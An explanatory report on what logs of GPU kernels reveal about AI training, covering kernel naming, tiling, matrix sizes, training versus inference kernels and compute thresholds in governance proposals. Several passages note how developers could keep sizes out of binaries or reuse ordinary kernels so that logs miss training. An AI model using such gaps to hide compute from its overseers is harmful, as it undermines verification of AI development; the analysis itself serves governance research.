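# What a record of GPU kernels can and cannot show about the AI model being trained

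## GPU kernels and the questions chip rules ask

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many small calculations at once. Developers train and run nearly all large AI models on GPUs or similar chips. GPUs run short programs called kernels, which are unrelated to operating system kernels. Some proposals for governing AI would have the chip, or the software around it, log these programs, fingerprint their code, or block any that are not on an approved list. What an inspector could learn from such a log depends on what it contains and which rule the inspector is trying to enforce.

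### From a line of Python to a kernel

The basic terms come from *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs. Every program starts on the CPU, which together with its memory is called the host. The GPU is called the device. A kernel is a function that runs on the device, and to launch a kernel is to start it, usually from the host. One launch starts many threads, often millions, that all execute the same code. The threads are grouped into blocks of equal size, and the blocks of one launch form its grid.

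NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* includes a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. The host passes it the memory addresses of the two inputs and the output, and the length of the lists. Each thread uses its position to select which pair of numbers to add, and stops if that position is past the end of the list. The host also chooses the number of blocks. With 256 threads per block, it launches the same code with four blocks for lists of 1,024 numbers and 3,907 blocks for lists of a million.

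Few AI developers write kernels themselves. Most write Python in a framework such as PyTorch, which chooses the kernels for them. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026), the documentation for a profiling tool, gives an example that starts with one line of Python applying a convolution, an operation common in image models. PyTorch passes the call to ATen, its internal library of array operations. ATen calls a wrapper around a vendor library, which is MIOpen on AMD chips and cuDNN on NVIDIA chips. The vendor library then adds a kernel to the GPU's queue, in this case igemm_fwd_gtcx2_nhwc. The host keeps adding kernels to the queue while the GPU works through them.

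Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which goes through a different NVIDIA library, cuBLAS. *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026), a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, profiled a single multiplication on an A100 GPU. The GPU ran a kernel whose name begins ampere_bf16_s16816gemm. "Ampere" is a generation of NVIDIA chips, "bf16" is a 16-bit number format and "gemm" stands for matrix multiplication. cuBLAS holds hundreds of such variants and picks one by rules of thumb. The tutorial then repeated the test with PyTorch's optimizing compiler on. The compiler merged two operations into one call on the CPU, but the GPU still ran the same cuBLAS kernel.

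When a model occupies several GPUs, another NVIDIA library, NCCL, supplies communication kernels, which move data between the chips or sum values across them. Other kernels are compiled while the program is running. Triton, a language for writing GPU code in the style of Python, produces the machine code for a kernel when the program first calls it. This just-in-time compilation can write a size into the code. In an NVIDIA tutorial on fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, one Triton kernel contains the constant 4,096, chosen to fit the width of the model's layers.

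### Training and inference

A neural network is a long chain of these operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from an input. During training, a loss function measures how far that output is from the right answer. The backward pass then computes how each weight should change to reduce the error, and the optimizer update changes the weights. Training repeats this cycle many times. Inference, which means using a finished model, normally needs only the forward pass.

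In NVIDIA's sample profile of one training step for Llama 3.1 8B, matrix multiplications take about 42% of GPU time. Attention, the operation that computes how strongly each token of text draws on the others, appears 64 times, once forward and once backward for each of the model's 32 layers. In a different fine-tuning run NVIDIA describes, a single matrix-multiplication kernel took 49.9% of GPU time.

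### What a kernel record can hold

Engineers already record kernels to find out why a program is slow. Their tools, called profilers, give a good idea of what a governance log might contain. NVIDIA's *Profiler User's Guide* shows the output for a demonstration program that repeatedly multiplies a 320-by-320 matrix by a 320-by-640 matrix on a laptop GPU. The table below breaks one line of that output into its parts. The count comes from the profiler's summary of the same program, and the counter comes from a session on another GPU.

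| Level of the record | What the profiler shows for this kernel |
|---|---|
| Identity | `matrixMulCUDA<int=32>(float*, float*, float*, int, int)` |
| Order | Started at 134.90 ms; the next run started at 138.71 ms |
| Count | 301 runs |
| Duration | 3.7037 ms |
| Launch arguments | Grid of 20 × 10 blocks, each of 32 × 32 threads; no values for the three addresses and two whole numbers |
| Hardware counter | 6,400 warps (groups of 32 threads) per run |
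| Data | Nothing |

Kernel identity is only the top row. It can be a name, as here, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the kernel's binary code. The name shows that somebody multiplied matrices of ordinary floating-point numbers. The words in brackets are types, which show that the kernel expects two whole numbers for the widths of the matrices, but not that the widths were 320 and 640. The 32 is a constant in the compiled code that matches the side of a thread block, and it would be the same for matrices of any size.

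A record can show how many times each kernel ran without showing the order. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of what GPU profiles leak about a model, describes two profiler modes that differ in this way. Time-series mode lists every run in sequence. Aggregate mode gives one line per kernel, with the number of runs and the total, average, shortest and longest times. For ten inferences of RoBERTa, a language model, one such line shows a matrix-multiplication kernel running 720 times at an average of 236 microseconds. That is 72 runs per inference, but the line doesn't show where in the model they occurred.

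The same kernel can take different amounts of time to run, even on identical data. In a Hugging Face tutorial, one kernel usually took about 580 microseconds, but a slow run raised the average over five runs to 1,084. The tutorial lists clock speed, heat and power management among the likely reasons. An inspector estimating the size of a calculation from its running time has to allow for this variation and for the model of the chip.

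If the record includes launch arguments, it shows some of the matrix sizes. In the demonstration program, the grid is 20 blocks of 32 threads by 10 blocks of 32, or 640 by 320 threads, which is one for each number in the 320-by-640 result. The grid does not show the third dimension, the length of the rows and columns that the kernel multiplies together, but it can be worked out from two neighbouring lines of the same trace. These record copies of 409.6 and 819.2 kilobytes from host to GPU. At four bytes per number, the smaller copy holds 102,400 numbers, or 320 rows of 320, so the third dimension is 320. The sizes are unusually easy to work out for this kernel because each thread computes one number of the result. Library kernels divide their work into tiles in less obvious ways.

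The standard tools do not record every argument. NVIDIA's profiling interface stores a kernel run in a structure called *CUpti_ActivityKernel9*, which has fields for the name, timestamps, grid, block and memory use, but none for the values that the host passed to the function. PyTorch's profiler can supply the shapes of the matrices, but AMD explains that it attaches them to the operation on the host, and only if the user turns on an option. This is convenient for an engineer but a weakness for an inspector, because the owner of the chip normally controls the host software.

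Hardware counters are counts that the chip itself keeps, such as the number of arithmetic operations or bytes read from memory. The 6,400 warps in the table agree with the grid, since 6,400 warps of 32 threads each make 204,800 threads, the same as the number of entries in the result. NVIDIA warns that collecting counters may change a program's performance considerably, because the profiler runs the kernels one at a time and sometimes repeats them to gather every count.

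The demonstration trace records the size of each copy of data but not the numbers in it. The same two matrices could hold fragments of text, pixels or temperatures, and every other row of the table would be the same.

### How large, which phase, what for

Rules for AI chips and models depend on the size of the model or of the training run that produced it, whether the chip is training a model or running one, and what the model is for.

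A model's size is its number of parameters, while the size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it used. Legislators have based their thresholds on the size of the training run. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule as an example of what better hardware could help to check. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.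 *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 survey of these thresholds, lists the European one as in force and the American one as revoked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model.

One run of the demonstration kernel takes about 131 million operations, so reaching a total of 10^25 FLOP would require about 76 quadrillion runs, or nine million years on that laptop chip. The kernel's identity would be the same after the first run as after the last, so it can't show how many runs there have been. Nobody currently checks such totals by technical means. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent way to verify them.

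These laws impose no duties on inference, so it matters little under them whether a chip is training or running a model. The distinction is central to proposals to halt AI development while leaving today's systems in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest of these proposals, drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-center GPU, outside monitored facilities. People could still use existing models. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1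 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so a data center could lawfully run either model but not train another on that scale. Under the draft, monitoring chips therefore begins with distinguishing inference on existing models from training of new ones. No government has adopted the agreement, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

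American export controls are meant to limit how AI chips are used. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. O'Gara and colleagues describe the aim as limiting military uses and surveillance by adversaries. The rules identify chips by their performance, which a customs officer can look up, but a chip's performance doesn't show what it will be used for. Ansari points out that the controls presuppose a way to verify who is using a chip after the sale, and for what, but don't provide one. Applying the draft agreement also requires knowing what chips are used for, since it makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

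### Code that arrives after boot

One existing way to check a chip is a measured boot, in which the chip or a security component beside it computes a hash of the firmware, the low-level software that loads first. A verifier then compares the hash with that of an approved version. A match is good evidence that nobody has altered the firmware, but it doesn't show which kernels the chip will run, because those arrive later, as the host starts applications. Triton's compiler, for example, produces a kernel only when a program first calls it. Of two GPUs with identical boot measurements, one could go on to forecast the weather and the other to train a language model. Proposals to log kernels would extend the same kind of check to code that reaches the chip after it has started.

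## One matrix-multiplication kernel serves models of any size

Models of different sizes often run the same kernel for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, because the host passes the matrix sizes to the kernel at launch. In those cases, the kernel's identity does not reveal the model's size. Some compilers do write sizes into the code, and the kernels they produce can reveal the width of a model's layers, but seldom the number of layers.

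### Size as an argument

Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns produces a result with M rows and N columns. In a layer of a language model, M is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the layer processes at once, K is the width of its input and N is the width of its output. The K × N matrix holds the layer's weights, so K and N depend on the model, while M depends on how much text is being run through it. Each number in the result is a sum of K products. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the whole calculation takes 2MNK operations.

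A programmer's worklog, *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, includes about the simplest kernel that can multiply matrices of any size. Each thread computes one number of the result. It first checks whether `x < M && y < N`, and does nothing if its position falls outside the matrix. Otherwise, it adds up the products in a loop that begins `for (int i = 0; i < K; ++i)`. M, N and K are variables, so the compiled code contains instructions to compare a position with M and to repeat a step K times, but not the values of M or K.

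Library kernels are faster and much longer, but most handle size the same way. CUTLASS is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for building matrix-multiplication kernels. In an example from NVIDIA's *CUTLASS GEMM API*, the programmer first chooses the number formats, the order in which the matrices are stored in memory, and the chip generation, here Volta. The compiler builds these choices into the kernel. The host program then calls the kernel with the matrix dimensions `{m, n, k}`, the matrices' addresses and spacing in memory, and two scaling factors. To multiply larger matrices, the host passes larger dimensions to the same GPU code.

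### How tiling works

In the worklog's kernel, neighbouring threads need many of the same numbers from the GPU's main memory, which is slow. Faster kernels divide the result into rectangular tiles and give each thread block one tile to compute. With tiles of 128 × 128, a block goes through these steps:

1. It works out the position of its tile from its own position in the grid.
2. It copies a 128 × 64 piece of the first matrix and a 64 × 128 piece of the second into fast memory on the chip.
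3. It multiplies the two pieces and adds the products to a running total for each number in the tile.
4. It moves 64 places along the K dimension and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the end.
5. It writes the finished tile to main memory.

The block uses each number it copies 128 times, which is where the speed comes from. The dimensions of the tile are part of the program. The number of tiles and the number of steps are not, since they depend on M, N and K. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaveTune*, a study of how to choose the fastest settings for a kernel, give the formulas. For tiles of T_M × T_N and steps of T_K, with ⌈ ⌉ meaning "round up":

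- tiles = ⌈M / T_M⌉ × ⌈N / T_N⌉
- steps per tile = ⌈K / T_K⌉

The table applies them to two layers that each process 8,192 tokens. Each layer is the first half of a feed-forward block, the part of a language model that handles each token separately. The block commonly widens the data by a factor of four and then narrows it again.

| | Narrower layer | Wider layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (M) | 8,192 | 8,192 |
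| Input width (K) | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Output width (N) | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Weights (K × N) | 67 million | 1.07 billion |
| Tiles | 64 × 128 = 8,192 | 64 × 512 = 32,768 |
| Steps per tile | 64 | 256 |
| Operations (2MNK) | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.76 × 10^13 |

The wider layer needs four times as many tiles and four times as many steps per tile, so it takes 16 times as much work. Both layers can use the same binary, in which case the kernel's name and hash are identical.

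The matrices don't have to divide evenly into tiles. NVIDIA tested a kernel with 256 × 128 tiles on an A100 GPU, keeping M at 27,648 and K at 4,096 while raising N from 136 to 256. The running time stayed the same, although the useful work nearly doubled, because the kernel always used two tiles across the width of the result. In a second test, raising N from 1,536 to 1,544 roughly doubled the running time. The smaller result had 108 tiles, one for each of the chip's processors, and the larger one had 117, so nine tiles ran in a second round. Effects like these matter less for large matrices. Zhang and colleagues found that treating time as proportional to work gave errors above 40% for small multiplications on an H100 and below 2% for large ones.

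The number of thread blocks also does not always equal the number of tiles. Many kernels for recent chips are persistent: the host launches only about as many blocks as the chip has processors, and each block keeps taking tiles from a queue until none remain. NVIDIA describes the code as a single loop that gets its next tile from a scheduler. An H100 has 132 processors, so both layers in the table could appear in a record as a grid of 132 blocks. A log of M, N and K would still distinguish them, and the experiments that estimate a model's size rely on kernel arguments and counters of this sort.

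### Reading a kernel's name

Kernel names often contain numbers that look like matrix sizes. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Conditions on NVJet kernels on Jetson Thor*, a user benchmarking matrix multiplication reported that cuBLAS ran a kernel with a long name beginning `cutlass3x_sm100_tensorop`. The table lists the main parts of the name in order, with their meanings under CUTLASS naming conventions.

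| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cutlass3x` | Built with version 3 of CUTLASS |
| `sm100` | For NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips |
| `tensorop` | Uses tensor cores, the chip's special circuits for multiplying matrices |
| `h256x256x16gemm` | Amount of work in one hardware instruction |
| `f16`, five times | 16-bit numbers for inputs, running totals and output |
| `256x256x64` | Tiles of 256 × 256, in steps of 64 along K |
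| `ttn` | Memory holds the inputs row by row and the result column by column |
| `bias_f16_relu` | Can add a constant and replace negative results with zero |
| `stream_k` | Method of sharing the work among processors |

The kernel's name gives the chip generation, the number format, the tile size and the memory layout. It also indicates that the kernel adds a constant and sets negative values to zero, which suggests a neural network because layers commonly end this way. None of the numbers in the name is a matrix dimension (M, N or K), so the 256 × 256 tile could be the whole result of a small multiplication or one of thousands in a large one.

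Newer names are harder to read. When the same user switched to 32-bit running totals, cuBLAS ran `nvjet_hsh_128x256_64x6_2x1_2cta_v_bz_TTT` instead, and the speed rose from about 60 to about 160 trillion operations per second. In this name, `128x256` and `64` look like tile dimensions, and `hsh` fits 16-bit inputs and outputs with 32-bit totals, but the chip generation is missing. The user had gathered that nvjet kernels were made for Jetson, NVIDIA's line of small computers, but a reply explained that they belong to cuBLAS generally. In another thread, *What is this kernel 'nvjet_tst_112x64_64x9_1x2_h_bz_bias_TNN'?*, somebody made a similar guess and complained that such names hide the chip version. A reply said the names are probably meant for people who have the source code.

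Even when kernel names were more regular, they had exceptions. In slides from 2020, NVIDIA listed names that began with `volta`, `turing` or `ampere`, each the name of a generation of its chips, but recommended them only as a first check because some kernels did not follow the pattern.

### Tile choice as a clue to size

The choice of kernel does give some information about model size, because libraries choose among variants partly by the shape of the matrices. NVIDIA lists cuBLAS tile sizes from 256 × 128, the most efficient, down to 64 × 64, the least efficient. Larger tiles reuse more data, but dividing a small result into large tiles leaves some of the chip's processors idle. cuBLAS therefore picks a variant using a heuristic that depends on the matrix dimensions M, N and K. Some frameworks instead time every option before training and use the fastest.

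Zhang and colleagues counted about 3,000 possible settings for one kernel in an open-source library. NVIDIA says CUTLASS has millions of possible configurations, though not all of them compile or run. Finding the best one for a particular problem by brute force means compiling and timing thousands of candidates, which NVIDIA says can take many hours.

Anwar and colleagues make the strongest case for this clue, concluding from profiles of 90 neural networks that each combination of layer type and size corresponds to a specific kernel call. That is plausible for a fixed set of models on the same chip and software, because the library then chooses the same kernel each time, but it doesn't mean that each kernel corresponds to only one size. In their RoBERTa profile, a single kernel runs 72 times per inference, so the layers clearly share it. Inferring a size from a kernel is much easier with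 a list of candidate models.

Without such a list, a small tile is more informative than a large one. NVIDIA compared tile sizes on a multiplication with M, N and K of 6,912, 2,048 and 4,096, and noted that cuBLAS would use small tiles only for much smaller problems. A 64 × 64 kernel therefore suggests a small multiplication. But once a multiplication is large enough to fill the chip with the largest tiles, there is little reason to change tiles as it grows further. The output matrix in the narrower layer above is about nine times as large as the one in NVIDIA's comparison, so both layers may well get the same variant.

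A small multiplication also doesn't imply a small model. When a chatbot writes one token at a time for 16 users, M is 16 whatever the model's width. Splitting a weight matrix among several GPUs makes each GPU's share smaller too. M alone can also change which kernel runs. In *Why does mojo build with matmul_gpu generate different kernels for different M*, a forum thread about Mojo, a programming language used for AI chips, a user asked why changing M produced different kernels when N and K stayed at 4,096, which kept the weight matrix the same size. The reply was that Mojo has several kernels for that weight matrix, a common shape in Llama 3, and selects among them according to M.

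Software updates also change which kernel runs. In *Torch.matmul calls nvjet_tst kernel in torch 2.7.1*, a user found that multiplications on an H100 ran an nvjet kernel under PyTorch 2.7.1 but one from a different family under version 2.6.0. To infer sizes from kernel names, an inspector would need to know which kernel each version of the library uses for which sizes on each type of chip, and would then get only a range of sizes for one multiplication.

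### The same record from a model four times larger

An inspector with a complete record from one GPU would know the order, count, duration and arguments of every kernel. The arguments would show the width of the model's layers, but they might not show how many layers the model has, because developers usually spread large models over many GPUs.

In a common design, each layer of a language model of width h has four h × h weight matrices for attention and two more for the feed-forward block, of h × 4h and 4h × h. That makes 12h² weights per layer, or about 805 million at a width of 8,192. Real models depart from this formula, but it gives the right scale.

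One way to divide such a model is a pipeline, in which each GPU runs a few consecutive layers and sends the output to the next GPU. The developer cuts each batch of text into slices so that several GPUs can work at the same time. If each GPU holds four layers, with about 3.2 billion parameters in total, a 32-layer model needs eight GPUs and has about 26 billion parameters, while a 128-layer model needs 32 GPUs and has about 103 billion.

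A GPU in the middle of either pipeline runs the same kernels on each slice, with the same values of M, N and K. For 8,192 tokens, the forward pass through its weight matrices takes about 5.3 × 10^13 operations. If both developers train on the same amount of text with the same number of pipeline copies, the GPU's kernel and operation counts over the whole run also match.

The rules could nevertheless treat the two runs differently. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On two trillion tokens, the smaller model would need about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the larger one about 1.2 × 10^24. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP, so the smaller model's developer could apply for approval, while the larger model's developer would be breaking the ban.

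The gaps when GPUs are idle may be a clue to the number of layers. A longer pipeline takes longer to fill at the start of each batch and to empty at the end, so its GPUs are idle for longer. But idle time also depends on how many slices the batch is split into, the order in which the GPUs process them and the speed of the network. An inspector would have to know the schedule to estimate the number of layers from the gaps.

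Counting the GPUs wouldn't reveal the model's size either, because a group of 32 could hold one copy of the 128-layer model or four copies of the 32-layer one. During training, the copies have to combine their weight updates, and a record of communication between GPUs could reveal this. Copies that only run inference can work independently. The inspector therefore needs to know which GPUs exchange data, as well as what each one runs.

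### Compilers that write sizes into kernels

A library such as cuBLAS contains kernels that NVIDIA compiled before anyone knew which models would use them. A just-in-time compiler such as Triton's runs later, when the program already has the model's sizes. Developers have the compiler write these sizes into the kernel's code to make it faster. With a fixed size, the compiler can leave out some checks, plan loops in advance and use fewer registers, the small storage locations that hold a thread's working values.

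Whether one kernel can serve many matrix sizes depends on the compiler and often on the programmer. In Triton, the programmer marks some parameters as compile-time constants, which become part of the binary. The host supplies the rest at launch. Tile sizes are normally constants, while matrix sizes can be either. By default, Triton also compiles different versions depending on whether an integer argument equals 1 or is divisible by 16, but this gives only a very coarse indication of size. AMD's *Kernel authoring guide* describes a similar division in FlyDSL, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, which has a special type for compile-time constants.

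PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, initially assumes that every size is fixed. If the program later calls the same code with an input of a different size, such as a longer text, the compiler normally produces a new version in which that dimension can vary. The weights' dimensions usually stay fixed. These assumptions affect the kernels that PyTorch generates itself, which mostly handle the steps between matrix multiplications. The multiplications generally still go to cuBLAS, as they did in the Hugging Face test, unless the user turns on a setting that also tries generated kernels and keeps the fastest.

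*DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses just-in-time compilation for all its kernels, including those for matrix multiplication. It compiles them while the program runs and saves them in a folder on the host. It can write N and K, the dimensions of the weight matrix, into a kernel while leaving M, the number of tokens, as an argument. The two layers in the earlier table would then have different binaries with different hashes. Because DeepGEMM inserts the sizes as C++ template parameters, they can also appear in the kernel's full name, like the 32 in `matrixMulCUDA<int=32>`. But the chip's owner can keep chosen dimensions out of the binary by changing a setting so that the kernel takes them at launch.

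With software like this, the identity of one specialised kernel alone can show the width of a layer, even if the kernel doesn't perform matrix multiplication. For example, the Triton kernel in NVIDIA's Llama tutorial contains the model's width of 4,096 as a constant. This is evidence about the model's size, but it covers only one dimension. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, has the same width as Llama 3.1 8B but about 47 billion parameters, because each of its layers contains eight alternative feed-forward blocks. The constant also wouldn't distinguish the 32-layer and 128-layer models above, since the same specialised kernels can serve every layer. Specialised code also complicates lists of approved hashes, because a change of size can produce a new binary.

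### Programs that contain a whole model

A compiler can also put more of the model into each program. DeepGEMM's Mega MoE kernel, by Zhao and colleagues, does this for models that, like Mixtral, have several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. The kernel combines five steps: sending tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts, multiplying matrices, applying a function to the result, multiplying matrices again, and returning the results. A record would have one entry for all five steps.

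XLA, a compiler Google developed, goes much further on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A developer typically writes a model in JAX, a Python framework, and marks a function for compilation. That function can be an entire training step, with the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update. XLA compiles it into one program for fixed array sizes. If the sizes change, JAX normally has XLA compile a new program.

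Such a program can contain much of what is missing from a matrix-multiplication kernel. Its description of the inputs includes the dimensions of every weight array, so an inspector who could read it could add up the parameters. Developers often write a model's identical layers as a loop, which keeps the program short, but the number of layers can still be read from the weight arrays. These are stacked with one entry per layer, so their first dimension is 32 for one model and 128 for the other.

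Dividing the model among chips can remove some of this information. If the developer compiles each part of a pipeline separately, the program for a middle part describes only its four layers and can be the same for both models. If the model is not divided, the program shows the model's size but not the length of the training run, because the host controls how many times the program runs. On GPUs, XLA usually compiles the same function into many separate kernels and often uses cuBLAS for the matrix multiplications.

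## Training, inference and non-AI work share most kernels

Anyone who can read an XLA program for a whole training step can see that it trains a model. On GPUs, the step runs as separate kernels, most of which also run in inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), which uses a GPU's power draw to tell training from inference, points out that inference has no backward pass and no optimizer update. Kernel identity can therefore reveal training only if those two phases use kernels of their own. Some parts of them do, but developers can replace several of these kernels with ordinary ones.

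### The backward pass of a linear layer

Most matrix multiplications in a language model are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies X, a matrix with one row per token, by its weights W to produce Y = XW. The backward pass starts from the loss, L, and goes through the layers in reverse order. By the time it reaches this layer, it has computed dY, a matrix the size of Y that holds the derivative of L with respect to each entry of Y.

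Each entry of Y is a sum of products:

y_ij = Σ_k x_ik · w_kj

The weight w_kj affects only column j of Y, and its effect on row i is proportional to x_ik. Adding up its effects on the loss over all the tokens gives:

∂L/∂w_kj = Σ_i x_ik · ∂L/∂y_ij

The right-hand side is one entry of a matrix product, so dW = Xᵀ·dY, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The backward pass also needs dX, because X is the output of the previous layer. An input x_ik affects row i of Y through the weights in row k of W, so the same reasoning gives dX = dY·Wᵀ.

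The table shows the three multiplications for the narrower layer from the earlier comparison, with 8,192 tokens, an input width of 4,096 and an output width of 16,384.

| Calculation | Matrices multiplied | Products summed per entry | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = XW (forward) | 8,192 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 16,384 | 4,096 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| dX = dY·Wᵀ (backward) | 8,192 × 16,384 and 16,384 × 4,096 | 16,384 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
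| dW = Xᵀ·dY (backward) | 4,096 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 16,384 | 8,192 | 1.1 × 10^12 |

All three multiplications use the same three sizes in different roles, so each takes 2MNK operations, and the backward pass, which has two of them, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. This gives the earlier figure of six operations per parameter per token. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* sets out the same correspondence and treats all three as ordinary matrix multiplications, which cuBLAS can carry out with the same family of kernels.

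The transposes can affect kernel names. Libraries usually run a variant that reads the numbers in a different order rather than moving them in memory. With PyTorch's usual weight layout, cuBLAS names often contain `tn` for the forward pass, `nn` for dX and `nt` for dW. An inspector who finds all three has some reason to suspect training. But the letters describe only the matrices' memory layout, and an inference program that stores its weights differently will call other variants. A trainer can also rearrange the data first and use one layout throughout. For ordinary multiplications on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, *DeepGEMM* supports a single layout and leaves any transposing to the user.

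Matrix sizes also sometimes cause the weight gradient (dW) to use a different kernel. In NVIDIA's tests with versions of cuBLAS before 11.0, the library computed dW without tensor cores for a batch of 4,095 tokens but used them for 4,096. The forward pass ran equally well with either number. Those versions needed the summed dimension to be a multiple of eight, and the number of tokens is the summed dimension only in dW.

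Some matrix-multiplication kernels are used only in training, because they merge the multiplication with a neighbouring backward step. NVIDIA's *Grouped GEMM + dSwiGLU (SM100)* documents one that includes the backward step of SwiGLU, a function that many language models use between linear layers. *CODA* (2026) lists similar kernels that include the backward step of a normalisation. Finding one of these kernels would be good evidence of training, but they exist to save time, and a developer can run the two steps separately.

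The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward work would be a useful clue in a record with counts, but it varies in practice. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and repeating the forward pass when they need them again, which raises the total work to about four forward passes. *RPEG* (2026), a study of low-cost training for reasoning models, includes this repeated pass in its estimate of training work. Fine-tuning that freezes most of the weights reduces the total, since frozen weights need no dW.

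### An inventory of shared and distinctive kernels

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled the training of Llama 3 8B on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. The forward pass contains normalisation, linear layers, attention, additions and a few rearrangements of data, as anyone running the model would expect. Matrix multiplications took about 60% of the time in both the forward and backward passes, and the optimizer update added little to the total. The trace also links each backward kernel to its forward counterpart and labels its layer. That information comes from the host software, so a log of kernel identities would not include it.

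Library documentation gives a more direct comparison of training and inference kernels. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, a grouped matrix multiplication handles several experts in one kernel. *DeepGEMM* offers one version for "training forward passes or inference prefilling" (prefilling means reading a prompt). It has separate versions for computing weight gradients and for generating output, the latter using a mask to skip empty slots. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, calls the first version in its source code. It also makes the masked version available, but no DeepGEMM weight-gradient kernel. *Accelerating MoE’s with a Triton Persistent Cache-Aware Grouped GEMM Kernel* (2025), from PyTorch's developers, likewise presents a single Triton kernel for both training and inference.

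| Kernel | In training | In inference |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Forward and backward passes | Every layer |
| Forward attention | Forward pass | Reading the prompt, and often writing the output |
| Normalisation and element-by-element steps | All phases | Every layer |
| All-reduce | Sums gradients and partial results | Sums partial results |
| Attention backward | Backward pass | Normally absent |
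| Multiplication merged with a backward step | Backward pass | Normally absent |
| Fused optimizer | Optimizer update | Absent |
| One-token attention and masked multiplication | Only where training includes text generation | Writing the output |
| Cache writing | Only where training includes text generation | Reading and writing |

The table groups kernels by function, and two programs can perform the same function with different binaries. In *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams write that training and inference frameworks "often use vastly different kernels". Training handles large batches, while a server may handle only a few tokens at a time, so engineers tune the code differently. An inspector who knew both programs could often tell them apart by their kernel names. This is probably the best argument for using kernel identity to detect training in cooperative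 data centers. But it holds only while developers use different code for training and inference, and some now have good reasons to use the same code for both.

### Attention and the cache

A language model handles a request in two stages. It processes all the tokens of the prompt together during prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time during decoding. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them. Training also processes whole sequences together, so its forward pass resembles prefill much more than decoding.

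FlashAttention is a widely used set of attention kernels that work through a sequence in tiles. vLLM calls a FlashAttention function for sequences of varying length, and a training program can use the same function to pack texts of different lengths into one batch. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a trainer that packs its data this way. Programs that make the same Python call may still run different binaries, with different hashes, because the library may compile one variant for ordinary arrays and another for a cache divided into pages.

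The backward pass of attention is a better sign of training. Forward attention consists of two matrix products with a softmax between them, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. FlashAttention saves memory by not storing the full table of weights, so its backward kernel has to recompute them tile by tile while computing three sets of gradients. The backward kernel is a different program from the forward one and uses five matrix products. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) tuned the two directions separately on NVIDIA's B200. For attention without a causal mask, they gained 13.0% in the forward direction and 10.4% in the backward direction.

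A backward pass may not follow even if a forward kernel saves the softmax normaliser, the number that makes the attention weights add up to one. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), the forward kernel saves the normaliser and compressed inputs for the backward kernel. But inference can use the normaliser too, since vLLM can return it during decoding to merge attention results from several GPUs.

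An inspector who finds an attention-backward kernel can be fairly confident that something is computing gradients. Training is the most likely explanation, though researchers also compute gradients to study which words influenced an answer, without changing the model's weights. The kernel's absence is much weaker evidence against training. A developer can write the backward pass of attention with ordinary matrix multiplications and element-by-element kernels, though this takes a lot of memory. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each attention head needs a table of 67 million attention weights, and 32 heads need about 4.3 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. Models without attention, such as many image models, never need the kernel.

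Decoding has distinctive kernels. In Hugging Face's *Paged attention*, one function handles batches that include prompts, and another handles batches in which every sequence has exactly one new token. vLLM also runs a kernel named `reshape_and_cache_flash` to write new keys and values into the cache. These kernels are good evidence that a model is generating text, but the same chip could also be running training.

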